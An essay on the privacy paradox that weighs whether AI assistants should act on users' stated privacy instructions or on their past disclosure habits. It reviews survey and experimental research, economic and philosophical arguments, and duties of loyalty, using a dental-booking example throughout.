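# Whether AI assistants should follow users' stated privacy values or their convenience-seeking behaviour

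## What the privacy paradox is, and the choice it leaves an assistant

The privacy paradox is the reported gap between how much people say they value privacy and how readily they disclose personal data. Shoppers who complain about tracking still carry loyalty cards, and patients who worry about who sees their medical records paste their test results into a chatbot. Researchers have argued about the gap for more than two decades, often because it bears on whether governments should restrict data collection that people object to but go along with. It also poses a practical problem for AI assistants, meaning AI systems that answer users and may also act for them, for example by sending messages or filling in forms. An assistant handles personal data on the user's behalf, and when the user's stated values and habits conflict, it still has to decide what to do with that data.

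### Where the term comes from

Brown (2001), in *Studying the Internet Experience*, reported on interviews with about a dozen internet users in south-west England, suggested by HP staff. Several disliked companies following what they did online, and one asked why a website should have their phone number when it was "only dealing with me over the net". Yet all but one held a loyalty card, which lets a shop record purchases in return for discounts. Brown called this mismatch something of a "privacy paradox".

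HP wanted ideas for products, so Brown did not present the dozen interviews as a measurement, and they were too few to serve as one. One of the ideas has aged well: a central store of personal details, guarded by software agents that would release them only in suitable situations. Brown wanted to know what value people would see in it. When asked how it would feel if a computer stored personal information and gave it to websites that asked, one interviewee was mildly worried that their four sons might get at the details, but did not mention the websites.

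Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, dates the name to 2007, when Norberg, Horne and Horne used it in the title of an article comparing what people intended to disclose with what they then disclosed. A review of the research, *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour* (2015), credits both Brown and the 2007 article, though the gaps they describe differ slightly. Brown compared a general unease with a habit, whereas the 2007 article compared people's forecasts of their own behaviour with what they did, and that gap is harder to explain away. Solove defines the paradox broadly as people telling survey-takers that they value privacy highly, then handing over sensitive data for small discounts or for nothing, and skipping inexpensive steps that would protect them. Experimenters had found this pattern before it had a name, and have found it many times since.

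Some scholars deny that there is a paradox. Solove regards it as a mistake in reasoning, and Cofone, in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, attributes the behaviour to uncertainty about what will happen to the data. Brown's own example is hard to call a paradox, because the interviewees worried about the internet, while the cards recorded groceries, which at least one of them thought too dull to reveal anything.

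### Stated, revealed and informed preference

Much of the argument depends on how we define what a person wants. A stated preference is what the person says they want, either as a general attitude or as an instruction. A revealed preference, a term from economics, is what an observer infers a person wants from their choices. If a customer gives a shop her birthday for a pound off, the observer would infer that keeping it private was worth less than a pound to her. An informed preference is what a person would want if they understood the facts and had time to think.

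Solove describes two camps that use these ideas. Those who make what he calls the behaviour valuation argument take people's choices as evidence of what they prefer, and often conclude that regulators should hold back. Those who make the behaviour distortion argument reply that biases, manipulation and lack of knowledge lead people to choose against their actual preferences. This reply needs something like informed preference, since behaviour can only be distorted relative to an undistorted preference.

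An assistant can find a user's stated preference in a message and infer a revealed one from a log of past forms. But nobody, including the user, has written down the informed preference, so the assistant would have to estimate it before acting on it.

### An attitude, an instruction and a choice

An assistant has to distinguish between general attitudes, instructions and single choices, which people often confuse. "I care about privacy" is a general attitude. It does not settle whether a dentist should have a phone number, and someone can hold it sincerely while giving the number to every dentist in town. "Do not give shops my phone number" is an instruction that specifies the data, the recipients and the action. Unlike an attitude, an instruction can be disobeyed, and an assistant that gives a shop the number has done so. Ticking a box is a single choice about one item and one recipient,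 often made when some benefit is on offer.

Solove mainly objects to inferring people's attitudes from their choices. The choices in the studies are decisions about risk in specific contexts, while the attitudes are general, so repeatedly disclosing data for little in return does not show that people place a low value on privacy. People also don't give up all their privacy when they share data with an organisation, because many protections remain.

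This argument works well against a comparison between a vague attitude and a particular purchase. It has much less force when someone gives a specific instruction and then does the opposite, because both concern the same piece of information, such as a phone number. Even then, the instruction and the behaviour may not conflict. An employer who tells her secretary never to give out her home number can still give it out herself without being inconsistent, because she has kept that decision for herself. An instruction to an assistant may work the same way, in which case the user's own disclosures do not cancel it.

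Single choices are also hard to interpret. One of Brown's interviewees habitually ticked the box on forms to stop companies passing on personal details. On a form where a box agreeing to marketing is already ticked, someone with the same wish has to untick it, and anyone who does nothing counts as having agreed. A log of ticks without the wording beside each box would reveal almost nothing about what the person wanted.

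### What changes when an assistant acts

A person filling in a form can decide whether to give her phone number without stating a rule, and she may decide differently next week. An assistant that handles the same field for thousands of users needs a policy, whether it comes from a developer, from training or from the user. That policy could be to leave every optional field blank or to copy what the user did last time.

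Forms are simpler to handle than permissions, messages or memory. A permission, such as access to a calendar or a contact list, can stay active long after the task that prompted it. A message has no fields, so an assistant asking for a late appointment must decide whether to mention that the user will be at a hospital that morning. Memory makes a fact that the user gave for one purpose available for later ones.

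Users do not always know that this is happening. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users about systems that extract details from conversations and look them up later, mainly ChatGPT's memory. The interviewees liked not having to repeat themselves. But some believed that the memory ended with the conversation window, others that their chats went into the model's training data, and several said they had no idea how it worked. The sample is too small to show how common each belief is, and most of the interviewees were students or graduates in their early twenties. Still, their answers show why behaviour can mislead, because a user who thinks the memory ends with the chat has not chosen a lasting record by talking freely in it. The interviewees asked for control, including consent before the system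 stores something and ways to edit or delete it afterwards.

Delegation also changes how much convenience people give up for privacy. Convenience here means the time, effort or money that someone saves by disclosing data or accepting a default. A person filling in a form herself may find it easier to complete every field than to work out which ones are optional. An assistant can work that out with almost no effort from her, so she can save that effort without disclosing the extra data. But an assistant can't get her a discount that the seller gives only to customers who fill in an optional field.

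The assistant could ask her each time, but she handed over the task partly to avoid such questions, and asking about every optional field would leave her doing most of the work.

### What people say and disclose to AI systems now

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February, found that about half use chatbots and roughly a quarter of all adults use them daily. About seven in ten expected AI to make their personal information less secure, while 3% expected AI to make it more secure.

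The most useful recent figures on disclosure come from KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation that polled 1,343 US adults in February and March. It found that 77% were concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools. Among those who had used AI for health information in the past year, 41% had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or a doctor's notes. These percentages describe different groups, so comparing them proves little by itself. The stronger evidence is that 65% of the people who had uploaded such information were concerned about its privacy, though only a quarter were very concerned. The poll included few of those uploaders, probably fewer than 200.

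This may not be a paradox, since someone can think a disclosure risky and still worth making. Most of KFF's health users (65%) said wanting quick information or support was a major reason they turned to AI, which fits the usual picture of people trading privacy for convenience. But about one in five cited the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and for them the alternative to uploading a lab result may have been no explanation at all. The offer of more personalised answers is vaguer, and most respondents in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) were unwilling to give chatbots access to their personal data in exchange for it. The survey could not establish whether they would still refuse if they had a blood test result they didn't understand.

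DuckDuckGo, which sells privacy products, surveyed nearly 2,000 US adults for *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) and found that 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. DuckDuckGo treats this as oversharing, and it may be, but these users may also have wanted privacy from people they know. In KFF's survey, 36% of those who used AI for health information said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. Still, 53% of DuckDuckGo's respondents did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. What people disclose without knowing this is poor evidence of what they would accept if they knew.

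Some findings reported as a privacy paradox are weaker evidence than they appear. Campbell, Bobkova and Shrestha (2026), in *From Framework to Practice*, surveyed 469 Canadians aged 16 to 24 about voice assistants and reported a persistent privacy paradox, with perceived risk averaging 3.61 on a five-point scale and protective behaviour 3.03. But the two averages come from different sets of questions, so the gap between them has no obvious meaning. In the same data, higher perceived risk went with more protective behaviour, roughly as one would expect if attitudes guided behaviour. Studies of users also miss people who avoid the technology because of privacy concerns. Gottfried and colleagues found that a majority of American adults who never use chatbots gave privacy concerns as a reason.

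### The dentist booking

Suppose a user has told her assistant not to give businesses her phone number or date of birth unless they need it. But for months she has filled in every optional field on web forms herself, including those two. She now asks the assistant to book her a dental appointment. The practice's site requires a name, an email address and a time. The fields for phone number and date of birth are optional, a box agreeing to marketing messages is already ticked, and patients who give a phone number get a discount.

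Her instruction is specific, but the assistant still has to judge what counts as "need". A dental practice may have a good use for a date of birth in its records, and for a phone number in case the dentist falls ill, even though the form requires neither. Her instruction doesn't cover the marketing box. Her history is no clearer a guide, because she filled in those forms herself, on other sites and for other businesses.

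An assistant that follows what users do would enter both details, collect the discount and leave the marketing box ticked, unless she has a record of clearing such boxes. One that follows what users say would leave both fields empty, give up the discount and clear the box, because that fits the evident purpose of her instruction. One that follows what she would want if informed would try to find out what the practice does with phone numbers, then choose as she would with that knowledge and time to think. It might take the discount if the practice only sends reminders and refuse it if the practice sells its contact list. The remaining view rests on contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. On this view, the assistant would give the dentist whatever patients ordinarily give for their care,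 quite possibly both details, and clear the marketing box because advertising is not part of that care.

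## The case for following what users do

An assistant that enters a user's phone number on a dentist's form to get her a discount treats the forms she has filled in before as the best evidence of what she wants. Defenders of this approach usually start by arguing that telling a pollster privacy is very important commits the respondent to nothing, while turning down a discount costs her money. On this view, someone who keeps giving out her phone number has already weighed her privacy against the other things she wants, which the pollster never asked her to do.

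Defenders add that people know their own circumstances. A user who prefers to keep her phone number private may still give it to clinics because she rarely checks her email and once turned up for a cancelled appointment. She has no reason to explain this to anyone, so an assistant that follows only her stated preference would miss it, while one that copies her habits would get the right result without knowing why. Defenders also argue that an assistant that disregards a choice she has made repeatedly for months puts its own judgement above hers.

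That complaint is a serious objection to an assistant that guesses what she would want if she knew more, but a weaker one to an assistant that obeys her instruction, because the instruction is her judgement too.

### The economists' argument

Cofone rejects the idea that people weigh benefits against risks when they disclose data, but cites two early writers who relied on it. Richard Posner, an American legal scholar, applied a rational-choice model to disclosure in *The Right of Privacy* (1978), comparing people who conceal discreditable facts about themselves to sellers who conceal defects in their goods. The economist George Stigler argued in 1980 that in voluntary transactions under ordinary competition, "there is no reason to interfere to protect one party", because the two sides will exchange the efficient amount of information given their tastes for knowledge and privacy. Efficient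 here means, roughly, that neither more disclosure nor more concealment would do them more good than harm.

Stigler asked whether governments should intervene in a bargain between two parties. An assistant acts for one of those parties, the user, and has to know her tastes before it can bargain for her. Stigler took tastes as given, so he didn't need a way to discover them. An assistant can use revealed preference, which infers a user's tastes from her past choices.

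A stricter version comes from the Austrian school of economics, which prefers the term "demonstrated preference". Mises Wire's *The Privacy Paradox that Never Was* quotes the economist Murray Rothbard's definition, that "actual choice reveals, or demonstrates, a man's preferences". On this view, someone who signs up with an email provider has ranked it above the alternatives she knew of, with privacy as one consideration among several, and nothing she told a pollster can contradict that ranking. The essay still urges readers to protect their privacy through their actions.

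But Mises Wire also describes the ranking as fleeting, tied to one person at one place and time. If so, last month's form demonstrates only what she preferred last month. An assistant that copies it has to assume that her preferences haven't changed and that the new form resembles the old one. These predictions may be reasonable, but the definition of demonstrated preference doesn't support them.

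### The experiments

*E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce* (Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt, 2001) reports the best-known early experiment, in which 206 people in Berlin, nearly all students, shopped online for a camera or a winter jacket with a chance of a 60% discount. The participants first answered questions about privacy, then signed a statement accepting that their data would go to an outside company. An animated sales bot called Luci offered them 56 questions, some useful for choosing a product and some deliberately intrusive, such as how photogenic they thought they were. Every question had a "no answer" button.

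Spiekermann and colleagues analysed 171 shoppers, who answered about 86% of the questions on average. The 50 "privacy fundamentalists", who had expressed the strongest concern, also answered about 86%, only about ten percentage points less than the least concerned group. The researchers called the results alarming and concluded that people do not act on their privacy preferences.

The same experiment also offers evidence for the other side, because stated attitudes predicted one disclosure fairly well. Before the questions began, Luci invited shoppers to leave a home address, without giving a reason. About 26% of the fundamentalists did, compared with 64% of the least concerned group. The product questions may have been a poorer test, since the researchers had told everyone that the search engine needed truthful answers to work, and answering was much of what the participants had come to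 do.

"The Privacy Paradox: Personal Information Disclosure Intentions versus Behaviors" (2007) asked people which personal details they would be willing to disclose, later had someone request those details, and found that people gave away more than they had said they would. Because the forecast and the behaviour concerned the same items, Solove's objection to comparing general attitudes with particular choices doesn't apply. The result supports the modest claim that people are poor at predicting what they will disclose. But someone who tells an assistant what to withhold isn't predicting her own behaviour, and she may be giving the instruction because she knows she would otherwise disclose the information.

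In *Unwillingness to pay for privacy*, Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch (2012) invited 225 Berlin students to buy a DVD, with their own money and a subsidy, from one of two branches of the same retailer. Both branches required a name, a postal address and an email address. One also required a date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked for a year of birth and a favourite colour. When the branch that required income was one euro cheaper, 39 of the 42 buyers chose it, which suggests that hardly anyone would pay a euro to keep their income private.

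The researchers then made the prices equal, and 15 people bought from Frankfurt and 17 from Cologne. This result is a problem for anyone who infers preferences from choices. The Frankfurt buyers gained nothing by choosing that shop, yet eight of the 15 said afterwards that they were less willing to give their income than their favourite colour, and all 13 who rated its privacy practices were dissatisfied. Beresford and colleagues suggested that either the stated dissatisfaction carries no information or the behaviour does not fit revealed-preference theory. A near-even split would also be expected if the buyers had paid little attention to the data fields when they chose, in which case their choices are almost no evidence of how they value income data.

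*Privacy economics*, Preibusch's post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, describes a larger follow-up that had different results. He and two other colleagues had 443 people in a Berlin laboratory buy cinema tickets from one of two sellers. Depending on the version, the more intrusive seller also asked for a mobile number or permission to send marketing emails. At equal prices, between 62% and 83% of purchases went to the seller that asked for less. When the intrusive seller was 50 cents cheaper, most people bought from it, but 29% of buyers paid extra to keep their mobile number private, and 9% paid extra to avoid marketing emails. A field experiment showed the same pattern, with an even larger share of purchases going to the less intrusive seller at equal prices.

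Both studies relied on real purchases, so a defender of revealed preference has no reason to accept one and dismiss the other. Together, they suggest that most people won't pay much for privacy but that many will take it when it is free, at least when the information requested is a phone number.

The most famous result comes from *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026), which first circulated in 2017. The study used a project that offered bitcoin to all 4,494 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some students a free pizza in return. The offer sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. In the World Economic Forum's *Would you give up your friend's privacy for pizza?* (2017), Athey said that people don't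 seem willing to take "even very small actions to preserve their privacy".

That conclusion is undermined by the fact that the addresses belonged to the students' friends. A student who hands one over shows how much she values a pizza relative to a friend's privacy, but not how she would treat her own data. An assistant with access to a contact list would face the same problem, since a user's willingness to share other people's details doesn't mean those people consent. An MIT summary of the later version also gives the pizza less prominence. Athey and colleagues' two main findings there are that small differences in navigation effort and irrelevant reassurance about privacy changed what students chose, and neither of these is a preference about privacy.

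### Evidence from a large platform

Laboratory experiments in which students spend a few euros are a narrow basis for a general policy. In *The Data Privacy Paradox and Digital Demand*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) studied people's everyday use of Alipay, a Chinese payment app with more than 900 million active users. Alipay hosts over two million "mini-programs", small apps made by other companies for things like renting bikes or ordering food. Before using one, a user must agree to share certain data with it, which can range from a harmless nickname to sensitive details such as a national ID number and a credit score.

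In July 2020 the researchers surveyed Alipay users and matched the answers to Alipay's records. They asked specifically about sharing data with mini-programs, which largely answers Solove's objection. While 93% of respondents were very concerned about privacy when asked about digital services generally, only 46% were very concerned when asked about mini-programs, 39% were concerned and 15% were not.

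The table gives the average number of mini-programs that each group opened for the first time and the number that it authorised.

| Concern about mini-programs | Opened, July 2019 to July 2020 | Authorised | Opened, August 2020 to December 2021 | Authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not concerned | 14.3 | 11.2 | 27.8 | 22.5 |
| Concerned | 15.5 | 11.5 | 32.8 | 24.6 |
| Very concerned | 16.3 | 11.3 | 33.4 | 23.8 |

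Before the survey, the three groups authorised almost the same number of mini-programs. Afterwards, the worried users authorised slightly more than the unworried ones. Chen and colleagues found similar patterns after adjusting for users' age, gender, city and experience with Alipay, and for differences between the mini-programs.

A designer who looked only at the number of authorisations would miss how worried users behaved differently. They refused requests more often. Dividing the averages, the very concerned turned down about 31% of requests before the survey and roughly 29% after it, compared with about 22% and 19% for the unconcerned. Worried users ended up with as many authorisations because they also opened more mini-programs. They were also more likely to have cancelled an authorisation or changed Alipay's default privacy settings.

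Chen and colleagues attribute the totals to demand. Very concerned users were active in a typical mini-program on about 27% more days a month than unconcerned users, which suggests that they got more out of the services. In a revised version of the study, *Data Privacy and Digital Demand* (2022), the researchers conclude that worried users who share data may be making a trade-off, which need not contradict their attitudes. This is close to what defenders of revealed preference have always argued, and it is the strongest support they have. But the researchers had a conflict of interest. Two of the four worked at the Luohan Academy, and when the team summarised the work in 2021, Chen chaired the research council of Alibaba, the company from which Alipay grew.

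People have drawn opposite policy conclusions from these data. ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank, cited an early version of the paper to argue against rules based on consumers' stated concerns. In the revised version, the researchers argue that stronger privacy protection is vital, because concern seems to grow as people use more services and could eventually make them hold back.

The main limit of the Alipay evidence for assistants is that users who refused the data request could not use the mini-program. Accepting therefore shows that a user preferred the service plus the disclosure to having neither. It doesn't show that she would have shared the same data if she could have had the service without it, which is the choice an optional field offers.

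### Why designers rely on behaviour

Even designers with no view on economics have practical reasons to learn from what users do. One is that it is hard to get people to answer questions. Alipay used a message box on its app's front page to invite 2.5 million active users to take a survey. Its records covered all of them, but only 14,250, fewer than six in every thousand, completed the survey.

The survey respondents were also unusually heavy users. In the year before the survey they had authorised more than 11 mini-programs on average, while a random sample of 100,000 users had authorised 2.4. A designer who relied only on their answers would be building for the heaviest users. The developer of an assistant is in a similar position, because few users will write a privacy statement (a short description of what the assistant may share or allow), but every user will respond to a form the assistant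 has filled in by accepting it, changing a field or giving up. The developer can collect these reactions with almost no effort, and they concern the tasks that people actually use the assistant for.

Records of behaviour can also be hard to interpret. Only 60% of the survey respondents said that they knew how to change Alipay's privacy settings. For the rest, an unchanged setting might mean that they were content with it or only that they didn't know how to change it, and the record doesn't show which. In the random sample, just 9% had changed the defaults, and Chen and colleagues suspect that many of the others didn't know how. The records cover everyone, but they are hardest to interpret for inexperienced users, who probably need the most help.

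Defenders can reply that interfaces don't explain everything. *Designing Consent*, a field experiment that varied the banners asking website visitors to accept tracking cookies, reports that users accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the design wasn't manipulative. For many people that is a real preference, or at least real indifference. But a designer who applied the most common choice to everyone would get it wrong for the large minority who chose otherwise.

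### How far a choice carries

A preference inferred from choices in one setting may not apply in another. Alipay users made their choices inside an app that many of them trusted. 80% of the unconcerned users, and 42% of the rest, agreed that they authorised mini-programs because sharing was safe in Alipay. Those answers give little reason to expect the same people to be as open with an unfamiliar website.

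Even within a single shop, people who disclose one kind of information don't always disclose another. The privacy fundamentalists answered most of Luci's questions, but about three-quarters of them withheld their home address. An assistant that inferred from their answers about cameras that they would share anything would have been wrong about most of them.

A defender could reply that the assistant should consult only the user's past choices about the same piece of information, made for a similar recipient and with similar benefits on offer. This would be much more reliable, but it would leave far less evidence to draw on, because a user who has filled in hundreds of forms may have booked a dentist online only twice. With so few cases, the assistant must either ask her or rely on other users' choices, and if it relies on theirs, it is no longer following her own.

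Critics also object that the experiments often involve data that hardly anyone would mind sharing. Cofone says many of them treat all personal information as interchangeable, although the possible harms range from spam to discrimination and people make more effort to protect sensitive data. The objection applies well to the shopping bot experiment. Most people don't keep what they do with their holiday photographs secret, and it would be rash to infer from this how they feel about their medical history.

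It fits the other studies less well. Monthly income is sensitive for many people, though perhaps less so for students with little income. People gave some Alipay mini-programs their national ID numbers and credit scores to rent bikes. Defenders can fairly say that people trade sensitive data for things they want. But the studies don't support a single exchange rate for privacy. In the cinema experiment, the share of people willing to pay to keep their phone number private was about three times the share willing to pay to avoid marketing emails.

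### The dentist booking on this view

The case for following behaviour is strongest for the phone number. The user has given it to other businesses without getting anything in return, so an assistant that relies on her past choices would infer that she would give it to a dentist for a discount. A few earlier bookings with clinics, if she had made any, would make that inference much stronger. She would get no discount for giving her date of birth, and the assistant would enter it only because she always has.

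Yet an economist should hesitate over that second field, because people's choices depend on how much effort each option takes. Now that the assistant picks out the optional fields, she can withhold her date of birth without any effort. Her old choices show what she did when privacy took effort, and the cinema experiment suggests that many people choose differently when it doesn't.

The same reasoning applies to the marketing box. Few of the cinema buyers would pay to avoid marketing emails, but clearing the box is free and takes the user no effort when the assistant does it. Even an assistant guided only by behaviour has a decent reason to clear it, unless the user's record shows that she wants such messages.

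Her instruction is also behaviour. She gave it to something that would act on it, and obeying it could lose her discounts like this one, whereas answering a pollster has no such consequences. If choices deserve weight because people live with the consequences, her instruction deserves weight too, and the assistant cannot dismiss it as mere talk just because she chose differently on earlier forms.

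## The case for following what users say

An assistant that follows what its user says would fill in a dentist's form as she instructed, even if she has filled in many forms differently herself. One reason for this policy is that what people say about privacy may be better evidence of what they want than what they disclose. Another is that people are entitled to have an agent do as they ask, even if they describe their own wants badly. Privacy research only partly supports the first reason, so the case rests mostly on the second.

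### Disclosure as a judgement about risk

Solove gives the example of a woman who tells an online bookstore the name of her favourite book in return for a $1 discount. He argues that this reveals almost nothing about how she values privacy. She judged, on one occasion, that letting this store know was safe enough to be worth a dollar, which doesn't show that she values her privacy, her personal data or even the fact about the book at a dollar. If the book attacked her employer and the store were going to tell her boss, she would probably want a lot more.

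The argument depends on separating how much a person values privacy from how likely a particular disclosure is to cause harm. Similarly, someone can value the right to vote and still stay at home when a local election isn't competitive. Solove also cites a study of social media profiles by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. Many participants listed their politics, religion and sexual orientation, but the odds of a man giving his phone number were three times those of a woman. Solove suggests that the women were avoiding unwanted contact. A phone number makes such contact easier, even though it is less intimate than a sexual orientation.

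He explains the Berlin DVD experiment in the same way. European law limits what shops may do with customers' data, so the buyers could regard telling a shop their income as low risk. That may be right, but it doesn't easily explain why buyers at the more intrusive branch reported dissatisfaction afterwards.

Solove warns against generalising even between nearly identical situations at different times, because people decide based on whatever is at the front of their minds. This is too strict as a rule about prediction, since a user who has given her number to three dentists will probably give it to a fourth. But his argument does show that an assistant can't infer how much she minds from what she will probably do.

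Solove's argument is also limited because he doesn't think statements measure the value of privacy either. He regards attitudes as malleable too, and thinks privacy matters for what it contributes to a free society, which no survey of individuals could determine. His argument therefore answers an objection to following what people say, but doesn't give a reason to follow it.

### Disclosure as resignation

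Another argument is that many people disclose information because they have given up on controlling it. Draper and Turow, in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (2019), define digital resignation as wanting to control what companies know about you while feeling unable to. They call it a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. If they are right, a disclosure may reflect only how much privacy someone thinks is achievable.

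The measure of resignation comes from a 2015 telephone survey of American internet users. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, Turow, Hennessy and Draper counted people as resigned if they agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and that they had come to accept having little control over it. They also asked whether respondents would let their usual supermarket record their grocery purchases in exchange for discounts. Turow, Lelkes and colleagues asked these questions again for *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (2023), mostly online and with slightly different wording.

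| | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,506 | 2,014 |
| Resigned, among all respondents | 58% | 74% |
| Would accept the supermarket's offer | 43% | 47% |
| Resigned, among those who would accept | 57% | 81% |
| Believed in such tradeoffs, among those who would accept | 32% | 50% |

Both teams concluded that people who hand over data are more often resigned than persuaded that the exchange is fair. This describes the respondents correctly, but it doesn't show that resignation makes people disclose. In 2015, the people who accepted the deal were no more resigned than everyone else, and the researchers found no statistical relationship between resignation and accepting discounts (a coefficient of -0.01), though belief in tradeoffs did predict acceptance (0.56). An effect is more plausible in the 2023 data, where 81% of those who accepted were resigned, compared with about two-thirds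 of the rest. But that difference is modest, and because the supermarket was hypothetical, the surveys compared people's stated attitudes with what they said they would do, not with what they did.

Interviewers in the 2015 survey asked the people who had accepted the supermarket's offer whether they would still accept if it drew particular conclusions about them from their purchases. Acceptance fell from 43% of all respondents to 33% if the supermarket inferred whether they bought low-fat food, and to 21% if it inferred the health of someone in the family. About half of those who had agreed to the general offer therefore withdrew when they heard a specific use of the data that bothered them.

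Users' resignation still gives an assistant some reason to follow what they say over what they do. In the 2023 survey, 91% of respondents wanted control over what marketers could learn about them, but 73% said they didn't have time to keep up with the ways of getting it, a task an assistant does have time for. Route Fifty's *Why people don't demand data privacy* (2025) argues that nudging people who feel helpless is less likely to work than dealing with what makes them feel that way. An assistant can do that for an optional field on a form by leaving it blank. A resigned user's past disclosures may show only that refusing seemed pointless, while her instruction describes what she wants now that the assistant will refuse for her.

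### People who sound as if they don't care

If what people say were generally the better guide, it should be reliable when they say that privacy doesn't matter to them. Colnago, Cranor and Acquisti tested this in *Is There a Reverse Privacy Paradox?* (2023) with Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

The researchers first asked 60 people what they did to protect their privacy, and turned the answers into a list of 77 behaviours, such as shielding a screen from other people or lowering one's voice during a sensitive conversation. They then showed 255 other participants ten random behaviours each. On average, these participants had done 7.7 of the ten at least once. Three days later, the researchers asked them to agree or disagree with 45 statements about privacy, some general ("My life is an open book") and some matched to the ten behaviours.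 The final comparison covers only 73 people, because most of the 255 didn't return, and the researchers used the answers of 37 who did as a pilot and then excluded them.

Of the 73 people, 52 (71%) had made at least one dismissive statement that clashed with something they did. This was a low bar, since one dismissive answer and one protective act could be enough. When Colnago and colleagues counted only behaviours that the person had put down mainly to privacy, 67% still showed a mismatch. When they also left out everyone who rejected being described as someone who might not care much about privacy, the figure fell to 23%. All the behaviour was self-reported, and the researchers ask readers not to put much weight on the exact frequencies.

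In a follow-up with 49 participants, the most common explanation for a general mismatch between stated concern and behaviour was that the protective behaviour had reduced their concern. One said they didn't worry about people seeing their information because of the settings they had in place. An assistant that took this as permission to loosen the settings would remove the reason the person wasn't worried. Others were concerned only in some situations, like the participant who was usually fine with public WiFi but wouldn't use it for banking.

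This weakens the claim that statements are the better guide, because it shows that "I don't worry about that" can be as misleading as a ticked box. Colnago and colleagues also reply to Solove that the vagueness of attitudes can't explain every case, since researchers have found gaps between specific concerns and matching behaviour, for example between people's attitudes to app privacy and the apps they downloaded. Explaining a gap also doesn't make it disappear, and they think that whether to call it a paradox is mostly a question about the word.

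However, none of the dismissive statements in the study was an instruction. A person who calls her life an open book is describing herself, perhaps inaccurately, but she hasn't told anyone to share her information. The study gives assistants a good reason not to treat a remark about privacy as permission, but it doesn't settle what an assistant should do when a user tells it to withhold something.

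### Governing one's own later choices

The argument from self-government doesn't depend on users describing their behaviour accurately. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people have desires about their own desires as well as about the world. His best-known example is an addict who craves a drug but doesn't want the craving to move him to act. When he takes the drug, he does something he wants to do, but he has sided with his desire not to take it, and Frankfurt thinks this matters to whether he acts freely.

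A user who fills in every field because it is quicker, and wishes that she didn't, is a mild case of the same thing. She does want to finish the form quickly, but by telling the assistant to withhold her number, she has said which of her two wishes it should act on. Counting the forms she has filled in would show how strong her habit is, but not which wish she wants to follow.

The comparison has weak points. Frankfurt also described a willing addict, who is content to be moved by his craving, and plenty of users may be just as content with their habits. A person may say "I care about privacy" only because she thinks she ought to. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so there must be some further reason for it to take priority. In the user's case, the reason might be that she was thinking about privacy when she gave the instruction,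 but about the dentist when she filled in the forms. That is plausible for some users, but an assistant can't verify it.

A stronger version of the argument is that a user gives the instruction to bind her later self. Odysseus ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begged for release when he heard the Sirens. His first order should have prevailed because he had foreseen the second and told the crew what to do about it. Users rarely do this. For example, a user who says "Do not give shops my phone number" hasn't said what the assistant should do if she later asks it to share the number.

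Some evidence also suggests that people don't want to be bound by their earlier privacy choices. Cofone reasoned that people who disclose out of temptation should want to commit themselves in advance, while people who are unsure of the risks should prefer to keep their options open. He ran an online experiment that put a price on both precommitment and flexibility, and participants' choices favoured flexibility. An assistant should therefore follow an ordinary instruction until the user changes it. Users who want an instruction to hold even against their own later requests can say so.

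### What an agent owes the person it acts for

Agents such as lawyers have long owed duties of loyalty, and some legal scholars want to extend the idea to companies that hold personal data. Richards and Hartzog, in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), distinguish two forms of the duty in American law. Loyalty means obedience when the person relying on an expert is fairly sophisticated and can say what they want. A lawyer can advise against a client's decision but must ultimately follow it, even when it looks like a mistake. When the person is vulnerable or their instructions are unclear, loyalty means serving their best interests. For example, a trustee may put a teenage orphan's trust money towards housing rather than let the orphan spend it on sports cars.

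Richards and Hartzog argue that companies should serve consumers' best interests rather than obey them, because most consumers know little about how companies use their data and have little power over those companies. They add that serving people's best interests spares them the work of managing their own privacy. This position supports following what users say less than a duty of obedience would.

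Their reasons apply best to a platform that collects data from people who have given it no instructions. A user who has told her assistant what to withhold, from whom and with what exception is closer to the lawyer's client, because her instructions are clear. She is still vulnerable, since she can't easily see what the assistant sends and its developer may profit from learning more about her. The core of the duty that Richards and Hartzog propose is to stop the developer from serving itself at her expense, and her vulnerability supports that duty, but it is a poor reason for the assistant to share a phone number she told it to withhold.

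Even a duty to serve someone's best interests may leave room for their instructions. In *Pernicious Loyalty*, Gold argues that loyalty has its own limit, which an agent breaches by paternalistically pursuing a principal's best interests while disregarding the principal's known preferences. Gold also notes that loyalty to one person can harm others, as when a lawyer helps a client at the expense of justice, so the duty can't justify doing everything a user asks.

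The law is not close to settling any of this. American legislators have included duties of data loyalty in several bills, but Richards, Hartzog and Francis (2024) acknowledged in *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty* that it was still unclear exactly what such a duty should require.

### One declaration in place of many clicks

Some privacy laws already let a person state a preference once and have it count on every site she visits. The main example is Global Privacy Control, a signal that a group of browser makers, publishers and researchers launched in 2020. When a user switches it on, either in her browser's settings or through an extension, her browser sends each site she visits a request not to sell or share her data. California requires businesses covered by its privacy law to treat the signal as a valid opt-out. The state's attorney general brought a case against the cosmetics retailer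 Sephora partly for ignoring such signals, and the company settled in 2022 for $1.2 million.

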